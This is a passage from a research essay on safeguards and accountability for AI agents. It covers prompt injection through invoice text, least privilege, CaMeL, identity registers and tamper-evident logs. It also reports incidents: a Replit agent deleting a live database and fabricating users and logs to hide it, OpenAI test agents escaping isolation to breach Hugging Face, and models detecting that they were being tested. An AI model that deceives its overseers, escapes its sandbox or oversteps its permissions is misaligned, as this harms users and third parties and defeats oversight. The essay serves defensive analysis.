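Li and Zhao say their position depends on two claims, one of which is that safety training can make a model less safe. A single sound example proves this, so later successes with other models cannot refute it. Only a failure to reproduce results such as the account deletions would count against it. The claim is modest, but it gives buyers a reason to ask how a model performed both before and after safety training.

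The other, much stronger claim is that training on inputs and outputs can produce only a superficial imitation of safe action. A model that stayed within its authority in unfamiliar settings, and when attacked without the usual warning signs, would be evidence against this. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind from simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. Li and Zhao could reply that Astra has learned better cues and still fails. But if the cues work in most new situations, whether the model's safety is an imitation matters less to a buyer than the 6.8% of tests it still fails.

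The argument also assumes that nobody has told the model what the user authorised. OpenAI gives agents a written policy saying when to stop and ask for approval, and with that policy Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3% and Sol's to 7.4%. A construction company could likewise put its supplier list in the prompt. But an attacker can also supply text, such as a forged note from a manager, and the model may believe it. It therefore seems more accurate to say that a model can read a statement of its authority but cannot be sure the statement is genuine, while payment software that holds the supplier list does not have to make that judgement.

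Li and Zhao also treat outside enforcement as a reason to remove defences from the model, which goes too far. Payment software can check that a cement supplier is on the list, but it won't detect that the invoice describes a delivery to a building site that closed in March. A model that flags such an invoice is still useful.

The proposal for measurement is easier to adopt. It calls for three separate scores, all of which a buyer could request: whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority and whether it resisted injected instructions. An agent that refuses everything scores well on resistance but badly on the task, and one that completes the task with access to the whole bank account fails on authority.

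### Limits for the agent that pays suppliers

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the titles of 28,560 papers from three leading AI conferences and estimated that there was 8 to 12 times as much work on training-time safety as on safeguards during use. They recommend older principles from computer security, mainly least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its task requires. They also recommend that software outside the model check every action and refuse any that nobody has explicitly allowed.

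For the construction company's agent, this starts with limits on what it can change. It can read invoices and submit payment orders, but it cannot edit the supplier list, raise its own spending cap or approve its own orders. Without these limits, the fraudster could use hidden text to make the agent add his account to the list and then pay it.

The list of allowed payees then blocks the $40,000 order, so money can go only to firms that the company already buys from.

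A cap limits how much money can go to those firms by mistake. If the cement supplier never bills more than $45,000 a week, a weekly cap of $50,000 for that supplier would stop a forged bill for $400,000. The builder could also cap payments across all suppliers at $150,000 a day. If someone checks the accounts every five working days, the agent could misdirect at most $750,000 before anyone looked. That is a lot of money, but it would be with known companies that the builder can ask to return it.

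Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. A second person should approve each new account after calling the supplier on a number already in the company's files, since the number on the invoice may belong to the fraudster. This works only if exceptions are rare enough for that person to investigate each one.

As a final limit, the software could hold the first payment to any new account for two working days and alert both the company's finance director and the supplier's usual contact. If either objects, the company cancels the payment. An honest supplier with a new account would be paid two days late, and the delay doesn't help if nobody reads the alerts.

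A real supplier could still bill for cement it never delivered, at a normal price and with payment to its usual account. Ng and colleagues propose a further check for problems like this, in which the system accepts a task as finished only when it has evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. Here, the software could withhold payment until the invoice matches a delivery note signed at the building site. They found a similar check documented in only 2 of the 12 public agent systems they examined.

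The other limits are as easy to test as the payee list. An inspector can try to exceed the cap, approve an order with the agent's own login, and cancel a payment during the delay, without knowing how to write prompt injections.

### Separating instructions from data

Least privilege restricts what a deceived agent can do. Another approach tries to keep untrusted text from steering the agent at all. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

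1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "read each invoice, find the supplier and amount, and pay".
2. A quarantined model reads the invoices and extracts the details. It has no access to tools, so it can't pay anyone.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a set of security policies before every use of a tool.

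Text hidden in an invoice never reaches the model that writes the plan, so it cannot add a step such as "email the customer list to this address". The system's structure provides this protection, so neither model has to recognise an attack. The hidden text can still corrupt the details that the quarantined model extracts. In the supplier example, it would replace the account number, and the plan would go ahead with the wrong one.

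The interpreter can catch this because it records that the account number came from an invoice, and a policy can allow account numbers only from the supplier list. But somebody has to write that policy. If the company's policy lets account numbers come from invoices, CaMeL will pay the fraudster while working as designed. Amounts are harder to protect because they have to come from the invoice, so the company still needs a cap.

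*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. The drawbacks are probably greater for open-ended work. If a manager tells the agent to follow the instructions in the site foreman's latest email, the privileged model can't plan for them because they are in untrusted text. The agent would have to stop and ask, or the company would have to weaken the separation. The company would lose little on invoice payments, which are much more routine.

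A later paper, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), explains that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some of Python's features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper still describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain their models, and as more precise than ordinary isolation. If an isolated agent has permission to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from.

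The design also makes testing easier, because a tester can assume the attack worked instead of searching for wording that might compromise the quarantined model. The tester replaces the model's output with whatever a fraudster would want and checks which payments the interpreter allows. A regulator could require this test, along with a copy of the policies, for any system whose developer claims it separates instructions from data.

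### Why a low failure rate is not enough at high volume

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action only once in 100,000 actions. That would be excellent by the standards of the experiments so far. Now suppose 2,000 builders use it, and each pays 500 invoices a year. Together they make a million payments, so the expected number of harmful ones is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 a year.

If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. The chance of at least one harmful payment reaches roughly 50% after 69,000 payments, which is less than four weeks of use. For a 95% chance of a year without one, the builders would need a failure rate of about 1 in 20 million.

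Whether ten failures are acceptable depends on what the agent does. Ten false payments of $40,000 cost $400,000, or 40 cents for each payment the agent makes, and the builders might save more than that in staff time. Savings in staff time would not make up for the deaths of ten patients whose ventilators an agent moved. A single permitted failure rate for all agents would be too strict for one of these uses or too lax for the other.

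The rate also depends on how often people attack the agent. If one invoice in 10,000 carries a hidden instruction, and one in ten of those instructions works, the agent makes one false payment per 100,000 invoices. If fraudsters send ten times as many such invoices, the builders can expect 100 false payments a year from the same agent, up from 10. A developer can test how often attacks work but can't guarantee how many people will try them.

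Failures are also likely to cluster because all 2,000 builders use the same agent. The average could still be ten a year, but an insurer that had saved for ten failures would run out of money in a bad year.

An outside limit reduces the number of failures that do harm. If an agent would otherwise make ten false payments a year and a payee list stops 99 of every 100, the expected number falls to one in ten years. The two rates can be multiplied because the list doesn't process the invoice's text, so text that deceives the model has no effect on it. Two safeguards that rely on language models may share a weakness. Anthropic's probes helped a great deal on average, but the stronger version of Shade still got through in nearly every scenario.

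Rates around this level already appear in practice. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That could still mean almost 100 cases in every million completions. Many of them might be harmless, so a buyer should ask how serious they were as well as how often they occurred.

### What testing before deployment cannot show

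A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/n. To show at that confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 actions, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

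The largest published tests fall well short of this. With its full safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 0.27%. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated attempts in the same environment are not independent, and Anthropic first developed the attacks against an older model. OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious problems with Astra as with Sol. Even if a simulation of that size had found no serious problems, it would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 18,000.

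More trials would help with ordinary mistakes, but Anthropic writes that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. One of its outside partners caught Fable 5.1 reading information outside its test environment, then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same loophole. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught it.

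Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards) sometimes detected this without writing it down. OpenAI lists the same problem among the limitations of its results. A payment system that rejects unlisted accounts does so whether or not the model detects that it is being watched.

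Enforced limits have a different weakness because they depend on how the agent is installed. A vendor can show that its software rejects unlisted accounts, but the construction company can then undo that protection by giving the agent an administrator's login that lets it edit the list. No test at the developer's office would reveal this, so the inspector has to test the agent where the company uses it, with the permissions it has there, and again after anyone changes them.

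## Whether an agent's actions can be traced to someone

Training and limits will not stop every harmful action, and the victims of the rest will want someone to answer for them. Suppose an agent orders $30,000 of cement for a building site, and nobody at the site knows about the order when the lorry arrives. To recover its costs, the supplier has to link the order to a particular agent, link that agent to a person or company, and show that this person or company is responsible for the order. If each step works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the supplier succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of cases. This figure is q in the economists' formula, and at 51% the rich firm in the earlier example has only just enough reason to buy its safeguard.

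### The links between an action and a person

Such a search and the repair that follows it would need six components. Chan and colleagues analyse five of them, and the sixth is an audit log.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | A verified identity, and an agent or one of its actions | A link between them, either public or confidential | The identity is false, or someone removes the link |
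| Agent ID | A unique identifier for one running copy of an agent | A label that others can recognise, with any certificates attached | A thief uses it, or nobody asks for it |
| Certification | A claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use, with evidence | A certificate that others can check and the issuer can revoke | The issuer checks nothing, or the agent later changes |
| Audit log | Each action, with its time and the authority for it | A history of what happened | Someone omits or rewrites entries |
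| Incident report | An account of harm, from a person or another agent | A warning, and a lead for investigators | Companies keep quiet, or false reports bury true ones |
| Reversal | A request to undo an action, with a reason | Restored data or returned money | The effect is physical, or the money has gone |

Existing logins make some agents' actions traceable. Banks have to know who their customers are, so a payment an agent makes through a customer's account can be traced to a legal person. Many other websites can confirm only that someone controls an account. A login token works for only one service, and several people can share an IP address, so neither reliably identifies an agent across websites.

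Anyone who passes on an agent's message can remove the principal's name, so attaching that name to everything the agent sends would not ensure that its actions can be traced. Watermarks are not much safer, since people can remove or forge them with fairly simple changes, as Bengio and colleagues report. A more robust method is for a trusted intermediary to record which principal the agent acts for, much as internet providers hold their customers' names and can give them to criminal investigators.

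Certificates have a poor precedent on the web. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, probably because dubious websites had the most to gain from a seal. Agent certificates could become similarly unreliable if developers pay for them and nobody inspects the issuers. Checking an agent's work is sometimes easier than checking the agent itself. A customer can run tests on code that an agent has written, and the cement supplier can phone the building site before loading the lorry.

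### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a register of agents, which came out of a workshop that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry. For the cement order, it would work like this:

1. A third-party register ties the agent to its principal and issues a pseudonymous identifier.
2. The agent shows the identifier to the cement supplier, who can confirm that it is genuine but cannot see the principal's name.
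3. If the order is large, the supplier asks the register for parts of the agent's profile, such as how much the agent may spend.
4. If the order turns out to be false, the supplier starts a legal process, and whoever holds the confidential data discloses the principal.

The profile would list the agent's models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. It would also name the principal, state what the agent may do and who gave permission, and leave room for industry-specific details. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow.

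The other party would decide how much to check. The supplier might ignore identity when an agent asks for a price, confirm that an identifier exists for a $200 order, and require proof of authority for a $30,000 one. Hadfield and colleagues would want stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Varying the checks seems right, since a uniform check would either slow down trivial requests or let dangerous ones through.

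Detecting harm across several platforms is one of the main uses that Chan and colleagues see for agent IDs, but the privacy protection makes this harder. The proposal calls the identifiers "pairwise", which in existing identity standards means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user. Two services then cannot compare their records to follow someone around the web, or to discover that the same agent has cheated both of them. The register could make the connection, but only by collecting information about where each agent has been. A leak of that information would help criminals choose which agents to attack and which websites to plant hidden instructions on.

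Disclosure through legal process works better for a $30,000 loss than for a $30 one, which few victims would pursue. The register's usefulness also depends on how carefully it checks principals, and even a careful register could lead the supplier to a shell company with no assets to pay a judgment.

Hadfield and colleagues think the register needs no new law or government body, because industry could build it from existing and proposed standards. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, also expects private companies to build most of these systems. But the government has to give others a way to verify any official ID an agent presents, for example by publishing a cryptographic key.

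### Copied agents and agents with no principal

A number plate works partly because cars are hard to copy, whereas an agent is easy to copy. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, points out that nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy of a model or an access key from another. If a departing contractor takes a copy of the construction company's purchasing agent and its key, both copies can order cement in the company's name. The register would correctly lead to the company, which would then have to show that someone else had placed the order.

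As a remedy, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to a piece of hardware. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Security chips contain keys that nobody can extract, and each chip could support only one identity in a given part of the register. Someone who wanted a thousand false identities there would have to buy a thousand chips. The protection is weaker for agents in the cloud, where the operator of a server can create virtual chips, and weakest for agents whose keys exist only in software.

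Even a secure key does not show what is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent's identity. This may not matter much for accountability, because the company that registered the key can answer for whatever it allows to use it. But it matters a great deal for certificates, because if the company replaces the certified model with a cheaper one, the old test results no longer describe the agent placing the orders.

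Legitimate copies of an agent also need rules. A purchasing agent might create ten copies to negotiate with ten suppliers. If each inherits a $50,000 spending limit, together they could place $500,000 of orders, so the copies should share the original limit. Hadfield and colleagues want a register to track each agent's ancestry and permissions, however long the agent exists. When two companies merge their agents, the register would also have to show which company granted which permission, because otherwise each could blame the other for an order.

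The hardest case is an agent with no principal, perhaps one that keeps running on a poorly monitored server after its owner has gone. Under the register proposed by Hadfield and colleagues, it would not get an identifier because there is nobody to tie it to. Drake, by contrast, states that human operators are "accommodated but not required". Under Drake's approach, an agent would have a permanent identity, and its reputation would follow it from one service to the next.

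Reputation can help a supplier decide whether to trade, but it does not cover the supplier's loss if the agent fails to pay for the cement. An agent with no owner and no assets is the extreme case of a judgment-proof party. Drake also works for 1id.com, which enrols agents in a scheme of this kind and would benefit from the standard. For consequential actions, requiring every identifier to lead to a legal person looks clearly better.

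### A log that reveals tampering

Once the supplier or an investigator has found the principal, they need to know what the agent did and who authorised it. The party that keeps the log of these actions may also have the most to lose from it. A common protection is a hash chain, which makes later changes to the log visible.

A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to find a second text that matches. In the version that Ng and colleagues describe, each hash depends on the current entry and on the hash before it:

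hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry in the log, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose that the construction company lets a clerk approve new bank accounts, and that its payment agent's log for the false invoice has three entries:

| Entry | What it records | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 9:00: the agent reads an invoice for $40,000, with a new account ending in 8832 | h₁ = H(e₁, h₀) |
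| e₂ | 9:04: a clerk named Moss approves account 8832 | h₂ = H(e₂, h₁) |
| e₃ | 9:05: the agent pays $40,000 to account 8832 | h₃ = H(e₃, h₂) |

After the fraud comes to light, Moss edits the second entry so that a colleague named Reed appears to have approved the account. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash now gets a value that differs from the stored h₂. Moss could replace h₂ as well, but h₃ was calculated from the old h₂ and would no longer match. Deleting the second entry would fail for the same reason.

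Moss's last option is to replace h₃ too. The three hashes in the file would then agree with one another, but the last would differ from any copy of the original h₃ that someone else had kept. If the software had sent h₃ to the company's bank at 9:05, the bank's copy would expose the change. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, that copy is 32 bytes however long the log is, and the bank cannot read the invoices from it.

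### What the hashes miss

The hash chain protects only the entries in the log. If the log covers only the payment software, but the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, a payment made there leaves no entry and every hash still matches. The company can reduce this risk by routing all the agent's actions through software that records them. An auditor should also compare the log with the bank statement, which comes from a separate source.

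A company that holds the whole log can also rewrite it from the first entry, because the hash function is public and the company can calculate valid hashes for an invented history. It can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Sending the latest hash to an outsider every hour limits undetected tampering to the past hour's entries. The outsider should have no stake in the outcome, so a developer who might share the blame would be a poor choice.

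Finally, a complete and genuine log can still record a payment that nobody at the company wanted. The agent read the invoice, Moss approved the account, and the money left at 9:05, but the hashes cannot show that a fraudster wrote the invoice. If the agent writes that the supplier has confirmed the new account, the chain preserves that statement whether or not it is true. Ng and colleagues call such a statement soft evidence because it depends on trusting the model. A phone company record of a call to the supplier would be much more useful.

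Many products still fall short of this standard. Ng and colleagues found documentation of structured logs in 7 of the 12 agent systems they examined. Even a good log is hard to use when agents share an account. If five agents pay suppliers through one login, the log may show only that one of the five made the payment. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43% of organisations relied on shared accounts for agents and 68% could not reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. The note combines surveys sponsored by security vendors, so the exact figures deserve caution, but giving each agent its own login is an easy improvement.

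### Reporting incidents and publishing results

A log records an agent's actions but not always their consequences. If one company's agent passes infected text to another company's agent, only the second company may see the damage. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting incident reports from the people and agents affected. These may be the only reports available when someone runs an agent on a home computer with no provider monitoring it.

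Agents could also flood such a system with convincing false reports. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would help, but some honest ones would then stay silent. Companies also have a reason to stay silent, because none wants a reputation for unsafe agents. Aviation deals with this through confidential reporting, which helps the industry learn but does less to hold anyone responsible. Agent IDs make reports more useful whether or not they are confidential, because without an ID the cement supplier can report only that somebody's agent placed a false order.

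Hadfield and colleagues also want AI companies to publish "model deployment cards", regular and perhaps quarterly reports on how their models behave in use. Part of each card would cover customers' use, including misuse, successful attempts to get round safeguards, and how often agents cheat. The rest would cover the company's own use, including attempts by agents to escape their restrictions, collusion between agents, and how many employees can access the model's weights. Auditors or regulators could see details withheld from the public.

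These reports could reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests before release, and they should cost little to produce because developers already have most of the data. But the numbers will be easy to misread. A company that reports 50 escape attempts in 10 million tasks has a lower rate than one that reports 20 in a million, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that doesn't. The reports would need to use common definitions, give the number of tasks, and explain how the company looked for incidents. Because they combine millions of actions, they would make a developer answerable to the public but wouldn't help a cement supplier find out who placed a particular order.

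### Undoing what an agent did

Reversing an action is the most direct remedy when it works. Banks can cancel fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that returns an agent's working environment to an earlier saved state. Reversal depends on a log of the agent's actions, which shows what to undo. It may also depend on certification. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor might have to confirm that someone had hijacked an agent before its owner could cancel a transaction. Without such a check, a dishonest builder could take delivery of cement the agent ordered, then blame a malfunction to cancel the payment.

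Whether an action can be undone depends as much on timing as on the rules. The supplier can cancel the order at almost no cost before the lorry leaves, and with a wasted journey when it reaches the site, but cannot cancel it once someone has poured the concrete. Similarly, restoring last night's database removes the agent's mistakes along with everything staff entered correctly this morning, and it does not recall a customer list that the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

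Easy reversal can also make people careless. If the supplier has to accept every cancelled order, the builder has less reason to supervise the agent, and the supplier cannot predict how much cement to produce. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay a premium or part of each loss, as insurers do. Charging the builder for the wasted journey would have much the same effect.

### How many agents identify themselves

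Few widely used agents offered reliable identification at the end of 2025, according to the best survey so far, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents for 30 leading agents and asked the developers to correct the results, but did not test the agents. Some agents may therefore do more than their documents state.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
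| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Present themselves as ordinary Chrome-like browsers | 6 |
| Sign each web request cryptographically | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key and confirm that the request came from OpenAI's agent. The signature does not show which customer sent the agent, so a victim would still have to get that information from OpenAI.

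Signed requests have since gained some support. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, now runs a programme for agents that sign their requests. Signing remains voluntary, though, and *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that such schemes are ineffective against browsing agents that do not identify themselves. The security company Arkose Labs, whose figures Stojan reports, found no verified disclosure in 97.7% of the agent sessions that it classed as legitimate in the third quarter of 2026. The company sells protection against bots and used its own classification, but its result is consistent with the index.

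Agents have a practical reason to hide that they are agents, because some websites refuse them when they identify themselves. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular websites under different names in October 2026, keeping the software and network the same. Websites that served an ordinary Chrome browser refused a visitor identified as ChatGPT's agent 21.2% of the time and an unknown research bot 5.7% of the time. In a related test, 61% of the refusals agents received disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome.

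Most of these websites seem to block agents more because their identity is unproven than because they are agents. Anthropic's real web-reading tool, which works from published addresses, opened 77% of the 180 pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it. The study tested only reading pages, not purchases, so shops and banks may behave differently. Even so, the current arrangement favors large developers that can prove who they are and gives smaller ones a reason to lie about their identity.

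Websites can recognise some agents without their cooperation. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit test websites and recorded technical details of each connection and browser. These details distinguished every agent from human visitors and from the other agents, and attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. Some agents still got past every defence in the test. Such fingerprinting can reveal which product placed the cement order, but not who was using it.

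### Standards still in progress

Standards bodies are working on the missing links, mostly by extending the systems that already let one program log in to another. *AI Identity* describes an IETF draft that would give each agent a cryptographic identity document, and a Google protocol in which agents can present signed cards traceable to their publisher. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, which is only a proposal and lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The April version of Drake's register was due to expire on 16 October 2026.

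At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, two established groups discussed agent identity, and a separate session covered tracing who had delegated a task to whom. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) observes that much of the discussion concerned old problems, such as delegation and privacy, which agents now raise faster and at a larger scale. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for, a question that a purely technical standard could easily leave out.

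In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a possible project, described in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes the project as still planned. The project would produce a voluntary practice guide for companies, with worked examples. NIST has meanwhile published blog posts, including Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports an official, Doug Cossa, as saying that federal agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

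Payment systems have made the most progress in recording consent, for example through the signed approvals in Google's payment protocol. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, are among those working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents. A company identifier would particularly help the cement supplier, because it names a legal entity that the supplier can sue. But nobody has yet combined these measures into a system that would let a victim reliably trace the first suspicious order to the person behind it.

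### Refusing agents that nobody can identify

Being able to trace an agent's actions prevents harmful ones only by deterring principals who expect to be found and held liable. Even if the supplier found the principal within an hour, the lorry would still have made the journey.

Identifying agents prevents harm more directly when other parties refuse to deal with unidentified ones. The cement supplier could require a registered identifier for any order above $5,000, and a bank could refuse to open an account for an agent without a known principal. The register's operator could also suspend an agent's identifier after its first false order, to stop the agent from placing another elsewhere. Chan and colleagues add that websites could give agents a separate interface. If harmful text were spreading from agent to agent, a website could shut down that interface and keep serving people.

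The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how refusing agents can backfire. If websites turn away agents that identify themselves and admit those disguised as browsers, honest developers will learn to disguise their agents. Websites should therefore accept cheap, reliable proof of identity before refusing agents that lack it, and they need a way to recognise disguised agents. Signed requests would suit small developers better than the published internet addresses websites rely on now, since anyone can create a signing key.

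Refusal also gives power to whoever operates the checks. Websites using Cloudflare or Akamai accounted for 75% of the refusals in the experiment. Chan warns that such companies could favour certain agents, especially if they also sell their own, and recommends that governments watch for this favouritism.

Banks are the most promising place to require identification, because they already check their customers and most harmful agents need money at some point. Agents that banks turn away could use cryptocurrency, which often has no identity check and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This relies on trained safety, which would not constrain an agent whose owner had trained it differently.

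None of these identity checks would stop the agent from paying the false invoice, because the agent is properly registered. The bank or the payment software still has to check the payee.

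## What incidents with deployed agents show

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how well safeguards and tracing worked when agents did damage. In the Replit and Amazon cases, the agent was doing ordinary work for a customer or an employer. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's similar cases began in the developers' own tests, where some of the usual safeguards were off. Those test cases are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, but they show how such a breach affects outsiders.

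### A deleted database and a disputed outage

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Ng and colleagues, the agent also created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion.

Either a model that reliably obeyed the freeze or a login without permission to delete live data would have saved the database. Better models have not removed the problem. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that the newer GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation, a risk OpenAI had warned about.

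The Replit customer knew whose product had caused the loss but had no guarantee of compensation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but only as goodwill. It also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $200 a month and loses a database worth $100,000 could usually recover no more than $2,400. The company might also need the provider's own logs to prove its claim.

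The facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. In February 2026, news reports said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its Kiro coding agent try to "delete and recreate" part of Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. A 13-hour disruption followed. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said AI was not the cause.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings. Its explanation doesn't rule out a fault in the agent, because excessive access does damage only when someone or something misuses it. Under both accounts, the remedy is to require a second person's approval before an agent can delete a live system. An engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage, so the case is weak evidence that agents are unusually dangerous and better evidence that companies give them too much access.

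### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions.

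*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents improvised a message board, which about 1,200 of them used in one week. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The break-in did not raise their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

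Better safety training might have prevented some of this. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Another had doubts but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. The test also left out the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. When the company later added them to the same kind of test, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

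Even that reduction might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to a lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). A hundredth of that number is still seven agents, and each could have used what the others posted.

The breach also shows the risk of relying on enforced limits alone. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws nobody had known about. A list of approved payees should be harder to defeat, because it does one simple thing, whereas a test environment has to run whatever code the agent writes. But an agent that can break into other companies' servers might also be able to break into the computer that stores the list and edit it.

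OpenAI believes better monitoring would have helped. It has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff also have to act on what they see. One OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board.

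Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert in its own systems, and announced it the next day. That was ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found the link by investigating its own systems, without using an agent ID.

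Safeguards on other companies' models hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to judge a request, and this applies here to requests from a defender trying to find out who was responsible.

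Hugging Face asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help its community build cyber defences. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue and that a start-up of about 200 people lacked the legal resources or the will (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He also called OpenAI a good partner. In the economists' formula, q is the chance that a firm has to pay. This case shows that q can be low even when everyone knows who caused the harm and the firm has plenty of money.

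The breach was still expensive for OpenAI, which spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating it. Experts cited in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, though some of it may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training to improve security. The expense and the pause give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but they do not compensate Hugging Face.

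In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed a lawsuit to stop OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. The lawsuit would not compensate Hugging Face, because it does not seek damages and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

### Victims who did not know

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

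The breach would not have happened if the agent had had no internet access or had stayed within its authority. The delay is more troubling because, for about three months, the government could not investigate, warn anyone affected or demand an explanation. It makes little difference to the government whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or reported it late.

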